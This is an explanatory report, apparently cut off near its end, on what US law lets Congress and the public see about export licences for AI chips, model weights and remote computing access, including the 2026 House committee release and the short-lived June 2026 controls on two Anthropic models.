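# What governments disclose about transfers of AI chips and model weights between states

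## Chips, model weights and the records a transfer leaves

Advanced AI chips, the weights of AI models and remote access to computing power all cross borders, and several governments require permission for some of these transfers. This permission is usually an export licence, which lets a named seller send a named item to a named recipient, usually up to a maximum quantity and under certain conditions. Licensing offices therefore hold detailed records of who wanted to send what to whom. Most governments publish no more than totals, and people disagree about whether the rest should stay confidential.

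The United States plays the largest role because most of the arguments are about chips from Nvidia and AMD, which are American companies, and US rules still apply to their products abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether to license exports of civilian goods with military uses, including these chips.

Governments seldom send chips to one another, and nearly all of these transfers are sales by companies with government permission. In late 2025, the office of Rep. Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a letter in which lawmakers complained that the Commerce Department had approved the export of tens of thousands of AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The chips were worth an estimated $1 billion. Although the exports were politically a matter between governments, the approval was legally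 still an export permission.

### What crosses the border

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs). *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) groups GPUs with certain memory chips and special-purpose processors as the semiconductors that supply computing power for AI. The two most important AI chips in recent trade with China are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's Vera Rubin line, according to *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants despite Pentagon* (Business Today).

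Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

AI capability can cross a border in three ways. A company can ship the hardware, copy a weights file to a computer abroad, or leave both where they are and give someone abroad access over a network.

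Remote access takes two forms. In the first, a customer rents chips, using the computing power of hardware in another company's data centre without receiving any hardware, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds*, 2026). In the second, a user works with a model that its developer hosts. The leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic typically sit on servers in the United States, and users elsewhere reach them through cloud services, so the weights never leave the country (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026).

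Because chips can be rented remotely, a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that after BIS tightened its controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in nearby countries. The shipping papers for such a chip may list Malaysia as the destination even if its user is in Shenzhen.

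### What the law counts as a transfer

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, define an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, including sending a file. A re-export is the movement of an item subject to those regulations from one foreign country to another, as when a distributor in Singapore resells a server to a buyer in Thailand.

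An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. The end user is the organisation that finally uses the item, not a buyer or installer in between. A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. Even if nothing leaves the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, if an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in a Californian office, this counts as an export to India. Reddie notes that whether letting a foreign national use a hosted model is also a deemed export remains open to debate. The Commerce Department's June 2026 controls on two Anthropic models made the question more important in practice.

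This scheme does not easily cover rented computing power. BIS had long advised that the regulations do not apply to providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 controls the hardware instead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. Total processing performance is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and the aggregate is the total across chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026),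 citing TechCrunch, equates the threshold with the maximum power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

### From application to use

A count of chips depends on which of six stages it comes from, and a different party keeps the record at nearly every stage.

The records of a transfer start with an application, in which the exporter tells BIS what it wants to sell, how much and to whom. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that for an H200 sale to China, the applicant must also show that the export will not reduce the chip-making capacity available to US customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip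 License* (2026), a House Foreign Affairs Committee press release of 19 November. That figure counts the chips companies hoped to sell, and because US law bars BIS from charging a fee for considering an application, a company loses little by asking for more than it expects to sell.

BIS then approves, refuses or reduces the request, and keeps the record of its decision. According to the same committee release, it approved more than 879,000 chips, roughly a quarter of the number requested. Much of the gap can come from a single customer. Business Today reports that Alibaba sought about 950,000 chips and got approval for 75,000, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for. Some lawful transfers need no individual licence, so licence totals leave them out. BIS's validated end-user programme lets designated companies move certain items without a licence for each. Under the November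 rule, according to WilmerHale, suppliers also need no licence to send chips to recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil that have a US headquarters or parent, provided the suppliers report to BIS monthly.

Before shipment, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the details in the Automated Export System. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can see these filings but the public cannot. The carrier has its own record, the waybill or bill of lading.

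A licence does not require anyone to ship, so approvals can far exceed shipments for months. The China entries that the committee released are labelled "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). On 24 February 2026 a senior enforcement official told the committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May about ten companies had clearance to buy, but none had received a chip. In July the head of BIS spoke of very few shipments, as Outlook India reported in *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

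The buyer's government can also restrict sales, and China did not allow H200 sales until the three months to July. Nvidia then booked $2.4 billion of revenue from them in the three months to October, before it halted all H200 shipments to China, including those that Washington had already approved. The revenue figure is useful, but it is in dollars and the licences are in chips, so converting one into the other requires knowing the prices.

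The receiving warehouse logs the goods on delivery, but it might not belong to the end user. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others through a few large distributors and small resellers scattered around the world. Each resale produces invoices and transport papers that stay with the companies involved. Diversion, the movement of an item to a place, user or use that its licence does not allow, can occur along this chain.

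A data centre records installed chips in its own inventory of racks and serial numbers. US record-keeping rules do not generally require such inventories, but data centres in the validated end-user programme must keep them and report to BIS twice a year. For other data centres, BIS has the licence applications and export filings. Avellar and Grunewald stress that these show cumulative shipments, not what is on site today. A chip that has broken down or been resold and moved elsewhere still counts in the total.

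Governments know least about the stage when chips are in use. The data centre's operator knows which customers run work on its machines. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre that starts serving a restricted customer above the threshold needs authorisation, even for chips it installed long before. The law treats this change of use as a new in-country transfer, but no chip moves, so there is no filing or waybill to count it by.

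### Why a copied weights file leaves no customs record

Most records of a chip transfer exist because carriers, warehouses and customs officers handle a heavy, expensive object. A weights file is copied from one server to another over a network, without passing through any of them. The sender still has the original, so an inventory shows nothing missing. The only records left are the sender's and recipient's log files, if they keep them.

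The law can treat sending model weights abroad as an export and require a licence, but there are wide exceptions. Under the BIS regulations, sending unclassified software or technology is not an export if it is protected by end-to-end encryption of a sufficient standard and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. The regulations also don't cover software and technology that anyone may obtain without restriction, which matters for developers who post their weights for anyone to download.

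In January 2025, BIS added one entry to its control list specifically for the weights of advanced models. It never enforced the entry and removed it with the rule of November 2026. The removal took away companies' main reason to file applications about weights, so few records of weight transfers now exist at the licensing office or at the border.

### Item-level data and aggregate figures

Item-level data record the exporter, item, quantity, value, recipient, decision and date for each application or shipment. Aggregate figures are totals over many such records, with exporters and recipients removed. The four licences below are invented and all concern the same country in the same half-year.

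| Licence | Exporter | Item | Chips sought | Chips approved | Value approved | Recipient | Decision | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm A | Chip X | 40,000 | 10,000 | $250 million | Cloud company | Approved in part | 3 March |
| 2 | Firm A | Chip X | 5,000 | 5,000 | $125 million | University | Approved | 20 March |
| 3 | Firm B | Chip Y | 20,000 | 20,000 | $300 million | Reseller | Approved | 11 April |
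| 4 | Firm B | Chip Y | 15,000 | 0 | none | Data-centre operator | Refused | 2 June |

A government might publish these as one line: four applications, three approvals, 35,000 chips, $675 million. Every number is correct, but the line would not show that more than half of the approved chips are to go to a reseller that won't use them itself, or that the licensing office turned down three quarters of the largest request. Dividing the value by the quantity gives about $19,300 a chip, which isn't the price of either chip in the table.

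Even with item-level data, the table lists only licensing decisions. It would look the same whether the exporters had shipped all 35,000 chips or none, as is also true of the real licences for China.

### Three audiences

A state's own legislature is one of three recipients of disclosure that matter here. It wants to judge whether officials apply the law as it intended. The lawmakers who wrote to the Commerce Department in late 2025 asked it to provide information on the H200 decision by 12 January 2026 and to brief them before issuing any H200 licence. Legislators can receive such material in confidence. In the United States, a confidentiality clause in the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the licensing system, affects what they may do with it.

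A country that hosts data centres may want to know what chips are coming in. Malaysia's trade minister, for example, said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. An exporting state can hardly trace a chip through foreign companies' records without help from the governments of the countries concerned. If states ever agree on joint limits to AI development, each will also want a way to check that the others comply.

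A government can brief its legislature or an ally and keep the material from everyone else, but if it publishes the material, exporters' competitors and every foreign intelligence service can read it along with journalists, researchers and voters. When the House committee put its licence records online on 19 November 2026, officials in Beijing could read them as soon as anyone in Washington.

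## What United States law lets the public and Congress see

US law makes export licence records confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee could put its China records online only because the same law lets a committee override that confidentiality. Without such a decision, the public sees only totals and cases in which someone broke the rules.

### The confidentiality clause

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls, governs the disclosure of information that officials obtain under the Act. Officials may withhold this information only as far as a statute permits, but there is an exception for nearly everything in a licensing office. The Commerce Department must withhold whatever companies submit, or officials obtain, in connection with a licence application, a record-keeping or reporting duty, an enforcement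 activity or "other operations" under the Act.

The confidentiality clause covers licence applications, licences, the decisions on them and the information behind each decision. It also covers companies' questions to BIS about how the rules apply to a product, BIS's answers, evidence from investigations, and anything that officials obtain or supply in connection with an international agreement. If the United States agreed to exchange chip records with another government, the American public would have no right to see them.

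Journalists and researchers can't obtain this information through the Freedom of Information Act, their usual route to federal records, because the act exempts material that another statute requires an agency to withhold. The confidentiality also has no end date, so it still covers a 2018 application for a chip that nobody makes any more. It covers the country of destination as well as the price.

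The clause lets the Secretary of Commerce release a record after deciding that this is in the national interest, but it doesn't define the national interest or set a procedure for deciding. The Secretary heads the department that handled the licence, and so has little reason to publish records that would embarrass it. The clause restricts only what the government discloses, so companies are freer to disclose their own sales. Nvidia, for example, has told investors about its H200 sales to China and its decision to stop them.

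### What a committee can obtain and publish

The department can't use the clause to keep records from Congress or from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It must provide licence information when the chair or ranking member (the most senior member from the minority party) of a committee with jurisdiction over export controls asks for it. The minority can therefore get records even if the majority doesn't want to request them. The clause doesn't give other members of Congress this right.

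Rep. Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, the ranking Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, relied on this right in December 2025 when they asked for the H200 records. They read it as covering approvals, licence conditions and supporting evidence as well as applications, according to Meeks' office (*House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*, 2025). They also wanted Commerce to disclose each approval within 48 hours and hand over the text of any agreement with another government about the shipments, Reuters reported (*Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses*, Newsmax, 2025). The clause sets no deadline for answering a request and doesn't require the department to report new approvals as they happen.

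Warren used the same power again in a letter of 17 July 2026, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. She asked for every "is-informed letter" that BIS had sent since May 2025 about shipping advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. In an is-informed letter, BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for a specified transfer, without publishing a rule, so the company's obligations can change without its competitors or Congress knowing.

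She also asked for licence data, every draft of a BIS guidance document, and the quarterly reports that chip manufacturers file under a rule meant to stop them from making chips for front companies. The clause gives committees "any information obtained" under the regulations. An application or a manufacturer's report clearly fits this description. It is less clear that a letter BIS wrote does, although the clause elsewhere treats BIS's licence decisions and advisory opinions as information of the kind it protects. It is even less clear that an internal draft fits the description.

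The clause provides no penalty if the department answers late or only in part. Lawmakers in both parties have complained for several years, under the first Trump and Biden administrations, that BIS's replies were slow and lacked detail, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Neither a committee that has the records nor any of its members may disclose information that a company submitted in confidence, unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. A ranking member can therefore read the records but can't publish them without support from the majority. The majority can publish them even if the department objects, and the clause doesn't require the committee to consult the exporters first.

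The House committee followed the wording of the clause closely when it released its records in November 2026. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) quotes the committee's statement that it "determines that the withholding of the following information is contrary to the national interest". The clause requires only this determination, so a committee doesn't have to explain how it weighed the exporters' interests against the public's.

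GAO can also see the records. Its staff may disclose information that companies submitted in confidence, or anything that would identify an individual, only to Congress. GAO could still audit the licensing system and publish conclusions that omit those details.

### The annual report on listed companies

A committee must know what to ask for to use its right to request records. Congress tried to reduce this problem with the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which requires BIS to report some records every year without a request. The Act, Public Law 119-34, took effect on 19 August 2025, after an earlier version failed in the previous Congress. Steptoe's *Trump Signs Bipartisan Export Control Transparency Law* (2025) reports that the Senate sponsors, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Mark Warner, complained that BIS was not open about which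 licences it approved or why.

The report goes to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. For each application, it must give:

- the applicant's name
- a brief description of the item, with its control-list number and the reason for the control where these apply
- the end user's name and location
- an estimate of the value
- BIS's decision
- the date of submission

The list includes applications that BIS refused, so the committees can see what companies asked to sell as well as what BIS let them sell.

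The report to the committees doesn't give the number of items. If a company applies to send $300 million of chips to a data centre, the committees learn the value but have to estimate the number of chips from an assumed price. The Act doesn't require the names of distributors or other intermediaries, although diversion often happens between the exporter and the end user. It also doesn't require the date of the decision, the licence conditions or the amount shipped. A committee can ask for these separately, but the report alone wouldn't show how long BIS took or whether any chips left the country.

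The report must also give the date, location and result of end-use checks. These are official visits or inquiries to confirm that an exported item's location and use comply with its licence. This may be the most useful part of the report, because the results show whether buyers kept to their licences.

Everything in the report except the aggregate statistics is confidential. According to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025), the confidentiality clause, section 1761(h), lets the full committee publish the rest if it finds that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. But the Act cites only the paragraph of that clause that lets the Secretary release records, and the paragraph on committees concerns information that they request. It is therefore uncertain whether a committee could publish the report on its own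 authority. A committee could avoid this uncertainty by requesting the same records under section 1761(h) and publishing those.

The Secretary must leave out anything that may jeopardise an ongoing investigation. This is reasonable, since a leak from a committee could warn a suspect. But the Act doesn't require the Secretary to state how many entries were left out, so the committees can't tell whether a list is complete. The missing entries may concern the cases of suspected diversion that the committees most want to see.

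Akin and Morrison Foerster both note that Congress could already have requested all of this information, but Morrison Foerster expects the Act to make it arrive faster and more regularly. Morrison Foerster also suggests that BIS may become more cautious about approving licences once it knows that the committees will see them. In Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025), a trade lawyer predicted that exporters might also be more cautious about applying. These predictions were made within weeks of the signing and do not include estimates of how large the effect would be.

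The first report was due by 19 August 2026, subject to the availability of funds. It is not clear whether BIS delivered it. The Act doesn't require the department or the committees to announce that the report has arrived. Its confidentiality rule doesn't cover the aggregate statistics, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish them. A legal deadline also doesn't guarantee a report. In a letter of 29 July 2026 published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren was still asking BIS for the 2024 edition of a different annual report that the law requires.

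### Which chip sales the report covers

The Act applies only to recipients that are both in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia, and on one of two BIS lists. The Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters generally need a licence to supply with US goods, and the Military End-User List names organisations that BIS considers to be military users.

The report covers Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, and SMIC, a large Chinese chip manufacturer, because both are in China and on the Entity List. It does not cover data centres in the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, since neither country is under a US arms embargo, so it would omit the Gulf approvals that Meeks and Warren criticised in 2025. It would also omit a sale to a listed company's branch in Malaysia, even if BIS had put the branch itself on the Entity List.

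Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of a total of 272,000 AI chips to the main Chinese buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. All four are on a third list, the Section 1260H list of companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Business Today reports that the Pentagon added Tencent in January 2025 and the other three in June 2026, after BIS had approved the sales. This list doesn't count under the Act, and RedState points out that it is separate from the Entity List.

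The annual report would leave out these companies' applications unless the companies were also on one of BIS's two lists. BIS's account of its policy suggests that they weren't on the Entity List. In its annual report for fiscal year 2025, BIS presented as an achievement that it had granted only 16 new licences to companies on that list in the last three quarters of 2025. It granted them only for unusual situations, such as closing down operations in countries under sanctions. It would be odd for BIS to approve large chip sales to companies on the same list a few months later. This evidence is indirect, though, and doesn't cover the Military End-User List.

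If none of the four was on either list, the Act's report would leave out approvals covering 272,000 AI chips, and a chair or ranking member would have to request those records. The committees would still automatically receive details of applications to supply companies for which BIS now seldom grants licences.

The Act's wording also leaves out any subsidiary in China that BIS hasn't listed, even if a listed company owns most of it. BIS extended its licence requirements to such subsidiaries in September 2025 but suspended the rule that November. The suspension runs until 10 January 2027, according to Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes*. Even when the rule returns, the Act might not cover these subsidiaries, because it applies to companies "included on" the list.

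BIS also has some control over what it must report, because it maintains the Entity List with other departments, and companies that aren't on the list stay out of the annual report. In her July letter, Warren wrote that there had been no additions to the list since 9 October 2025, although she mentioned four additions in 2026 in one of the letter's questions. BIS added 465 entries in 2023. Warren also cited a Reuters report that the government had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks.

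### The totals BIS publishes

The Bureau of Industry and Security's separate *Annual Report to Congress* is public. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, taking an average of 62 days. The main text doesn't break the applications down by product or country or give a total for AI chips, so readers can't tell from it how many chip exports BIS approved that year.

BIS and Warren interpret even these broad totals differently. BIS compares the 62 days with the 90 days that the law allows and with its average of 60 days in 2024. Warren compares them with 38 days in 2023, and adds that BIS processed 20% fewer applications than it did in an average year between 2019 and 2023. Neither comparison shows the size of the backlog. An application that BIS never decides doesn't raise the average processing time, which is presumably why Warren asked how many applications BIS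 had received as well as how many it had processed.

The law requires the report to include a summary of approved applications for "proscribed persons". BIS wrote that the Biden administration had granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly for SMIC and Huawei, and compared this with the 16 granted in the last three quarters of 2025. The second count covers a much shorter period and leaves out the first quarter of 2025, but the fall is far too large for the difference in periods to explain. The report doesn't give the value of any of these licences or name the companies that benefited from the 16.

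BIS also completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. It made 54 before it decided on a licence or before the goods shipped, and 1,786 after shipment. The main text doesn't give the results of the checks or say how many involved AI chips.

The report has much more detail about companies that broke the rules. One entry describes how GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, exported about 5,697 silicon wafers worth $17,101,679 without permission to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese company on the Entity List. It also gives the date of the order and the $500,000 penalty. For lawful shipments, the exporter, item, quantity, value and recipient stay confidential.

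### Shipment declarations

Under 13 U.S.C. 301(g), exporters' declarations to the Automated Export System are exempt from public disclosure unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national interest. This exemption matters to anyone who wants to compare licences with shipments, because the declarations are the closest thing the government has to a routine record of what left the country.

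The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* lets federal agencies use export declarations to prepare statistics, enforce export law and assess security threats. An exporter can get back the information it filed if it needs it for compliance or audits, but it may not give the official record to a foreign government for any purpose. If Malaysia wanted to check a chip importer's claims, the American exporter couldn't hand over its declaration. It would have to use its own invoices or transport papers, or the two governments would have to find another way to share the information.

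As a partial exception, customs rules allow the public release of data from ships' manifests, although a shipper can ask to keep its name and address confidential. These data are of limited use for tracking AI chips, which exporters usually send by air because they are light for their value.

The regulation does not give any congressional committee the power to publish declarations. A chair or ranking member can demand information that officials obtained under the export control regulations, but the Census Bureau collects the declarations under a different statute, so it is less certain that a committee can obtain them the way it can obtain a licence application. Without the declarations, a committee may know what BIS approved but have to ask BIS how much was shipped.

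### The releases of 2021 and 2023

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had published licence information before 2026. In October 2021, Rep. Michael McCaul, then its senior Republican, released figures for suppliers to Huawei and SMIC, both on the Entity List. Between November 2020 and April 2021, Huawei's suppliers received 113 licences worth $61 billion and SMIC's received 188 worth nearly $42 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (2023). The Huawei licences averaged about $540 million each.

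In March 2023, McCaul, by then the chair, released figures for the first three months of 2022 after the committee gave its consent. BIS had decided on 242 applications to supply Chinese companies on the Entity List. It approved 192, worth over $23 billion in total, denied 19 and returned 31 without action. The approval rate was 79%, or 91% excluding the applications it returned.

McCaul called the approvals unacceptable and said critical US technology was going to China's surveillance and military efforts. The Commerce Department replied that the licences mainly concerned low-technology goods and other items that posed no significant security concern. It also said four departments had reviewed them, some followed policies set under Trump, and exporters tend to apply for licences they expect to get. The committee's chart only partly supports the department, because 115 of the 192 approved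 licences included controlled technology, though such technology is not necessarily advanced.

Most importantly, the department said that licences generally last four years and that exporters don't fully use a substantial number of them. The $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers was therefore the maximum they could sell over several years, or about $15 billion a year if spread evenly over four.

In its reply, as reported by Reuters, the department didn't give a figure for the unused share. It could have checked exporters' declarations for goods that left the United States, and the Secretary had the power to release a total in the national interest. With that total, readers could have judged whether the unused share was a few per cent or most of the $23 billion.

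## What is disclosed about model weights and remote access

BIS has a record of the exporter, quantity and recipient for each licensed chip sale. It has far less information about model weights and rented computing power, because US rules have seldom required companies to ask permission to provide them. Most of what the public knows about these transfers comes from company statements, documents that reached the press and the text of the rules.

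### The 2025 control on weights

The Biden administration made the first attempt to license exports of model weights. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the administration left office, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The framework set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added the weights of the most advanced models to the control list, under the number 4E091.

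This entry covered only closed weights, which a developer keeps to itself or shares under restrictions, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The entry applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that few models, if any, had reached by then. BIS also extended US authority to such weights anywhere in the world, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. For example, moving a copy from London to another country could have required a US licence.

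Under the framework, a developer that needed a licence would have had to tell BIS which weights it wanted to send, where and to whom. The framework also limited how many chips some data-centre operators could receive in each country, and BIS would have needed a running count by country to enforce those limits. Companies would have supplied all of this information, and section 1761(h) would have kept it confidential, but BIS could still have published totals, such as the number of licences for weights by country.

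Companies never had to create most of these records. Shortly before the May deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime. No developer ever had to apply for a licence under 4E091. The entry stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026. For eighteen months, the regulations therefore contained a licence requirement that BIS had said it would not enforce, which made them a poor guide to what records existed.

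### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

In the government's next attempt to control a model, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, on 12 June 2026. Officials didn't publish the letter, which applied only to Anthropic, but the law firm Mayer Brown describes it in an article on Mondaq (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

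The public learned of the letter from Anthropic, which announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all users because it could not block only foreign persons at such short notice. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) notes that the government did not publish the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. The public first heard the government's reasons from Anthropic, which said officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safety controls. The company disputed those reasons, saying the weaknesses were minor and common to other developers' models.

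This order of events also made the letter hard to judge. Just Security's analysis, written without the text, correctly identified the Export Control Reform Act as the likely authority, but the power it described under that Act concerned weapons of mass destruction. Copies of the letter later reached the press, and Mondaq gives two different grounds. One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

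The second ground fits the letter badly, since the letter applied to people of every foreign nationality. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it could find no precedent for using that rule to impose a worldwide licence requirement. Outsiders could make this criticism only once they knew what the letter cited.

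Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It exempted "certain trusted partners" listed in an Annex A, as well as the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The exemption applied to Mythos 5 and did not mention Fable 5. Anthropic announced that the government had approved Mythos 5 for a "set of U.S. organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure". This description gives the type of organisation but not the names or number.

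On the same day, another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners whose participation it had "shared with the government". The arrangement was voluntary, and the developer described it as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a process for future releases. Officials therefore had lists of approved users for models from two companies, one through an export control and the other through this voluntary arrangement. A count of export licences would have included neither list, because the first came under an exemption and the second didn't involve licensing.

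The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter. If Anthropic applied for any licences in that time, section 1761(h) protects the applications from disclosure. There was no reason to file more after the withdrawal, so the case probably left few ordinary licensing records, if any.

The head of BIS testified that there had been no interagency review of the letter. Several departments usually review a sensitive licence application, and each can keep its own record of its advice. If only Commerce considered the letter, Congress has fewer places to look for the reasoning behind the decision.

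Members of Congress sent questions about the case, and the chair or ranking member of a committee with jurisdiction can also demand records. But Senator Warren's July 2026 request for is-informed letters may not have covered these two, because it concerned letters about shipping chips to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

Lawsuits can also put government documents and reasoning on the public record. Mondaq reports that Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the first letter, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. This suit may reveal less, since the department withdrew the requirement before a court was likely to rule on it.

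Both legal commentaries suggest ways for the department to disclose more without releasing Anthropic's file. Just Security proposed public guidance on the threat, the steps that would reduce it and the likelihood that other models had similar weaknesses. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could identify the technical features that worried it and publish a control in a category of its list reserved for newly controlled items. Other developers would then know whether their models were affected. Commercial confidentiality is a weak objection to either proposal, because a general rule need not contain any company's prices, customers or plans. A security objection is stronger, because a precise description of a dangerous weakness could help someone exploit it.

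### Access to a model and possession of its weights

The June letter covered both sending someone a model's weights and letting someone use the model through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which a user's software sends requests and receives answers. With API access, the weights stay on the developer's servers.

The difference between providing remote access and transferring weights matters most when a government changes its mind. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone within a day because it controlled the servers. If it had sent the weights to a foreign company, that company could have kept running its copy. Remote access also leaves better records, because a developer normally has an account, a payment and a request history for each customer, whereas the recipient of a weights file can use it without the developer knowing.

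In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote access as outside its control, saying that using software over a network isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when the letter to Anthropic treated API access as a "release" of controlled technology. According to Mayer Brown, Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items, which suggests that lawmakers thought the agency lacked this authority.

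The letter treated a model itself as controlled technology, which was also new. The 2025 framework covered weights but did not address whether a model is technology. Under the regulations, technology is information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter didn't identify that item for either model.

The meaning of any official figure would depend on these legal questions. Suppose BIS published the number of foreign recipients it had approved for a certain model. The figure could include thousands of people who use the model through a website if access counts as an export, but it might include just two data centres if only weights count. The smaller figure would cover transfers that nobody can reverse. A government that reports on exports of "AI models" would therefore have to say whether its figure includes access or only weights.

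### Closed weights held abroad

A developer can keep its weights closed and still store copies in other countries. If a cloud company runs a closed model on chips in Frankfurt, it needs a copy of the weights there. Customers can use the model without receiving the weights, but the weights have still crossed a border, and their security now depends partly on the German site.

Cloud companies publish lists of the regions where customers can use each model. These lists give some idea of where copies of the model may be, but a provider may accept a request in one region and process it in another. The lists also don't show how many copies exist or who could remove one.

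An announcement that an agreement gives a foreign government access to a model doesn't show that the government has received the weights. A government institute that tests a model may use it through an API, send staff to the developer's premises or hold the weights on its own machines. All three can be described as "access", but only the last gives the institute a copy.

The US government publishes no figure that would settle such questions. Since BIS removed 4E091, its control list has had no entry specifically for model weights. Its public annual report does not break down licence applications by product. The separate report on listed companies would mention weights only if somebody applied for a licence to send them to one of those companies. For information about closed weights held abroad, the public depends on what developers, cloud companies and host governments choose to announce.

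A useful disclosure could be short. It would include the model, the country, who operates the machines, and whether that operator can copy the weights. These details would not reveal the weights, though a developer might reasonably object to also disclosing the exact building.

### Open weights

A developer that releases open weights discloses the weights themselves, so anyone can download, run, test and alter them. The developer needs no export licence to release them, and would not have needed one under the 2025 framework. No government has to tell its legislature that a foreign company received the weights, because everyone can assume that any foreign company could have them.

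The recipients are much harder to identify. A website that hosts the file can count downloads, but one person may download it ten times, and one company may copy a single download to a thousand machines. Other people can post the file elsewhere, and the original website can't count those downloads. A download from an IP address in Singapore doesn't show where the user lives or who employs them.

A developer can try to keep track of who has a model's weights by asking people to apply for them. Meta did this with its first LLaMA model in February 2023, offering the weights to researchers case by case. Within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download, so Meta's list of approved applicants no longer included everyone who had the model.

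When model weights are released openly, anyone can study exactly what crossed the border, but the public can't tell who has it. If a government licensed a transfer of closed weights confidentially, officials would know the intended recipient, but the public would not, and might not know that a transfer had taken place. Of the two, only licences could be used to count transfers between named countries.

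### Renting chips in third countries

Renting computing power creates many commercial records, such as contracts, invoices and usage logs, but governments have had little access to them because the customer receives no chips.

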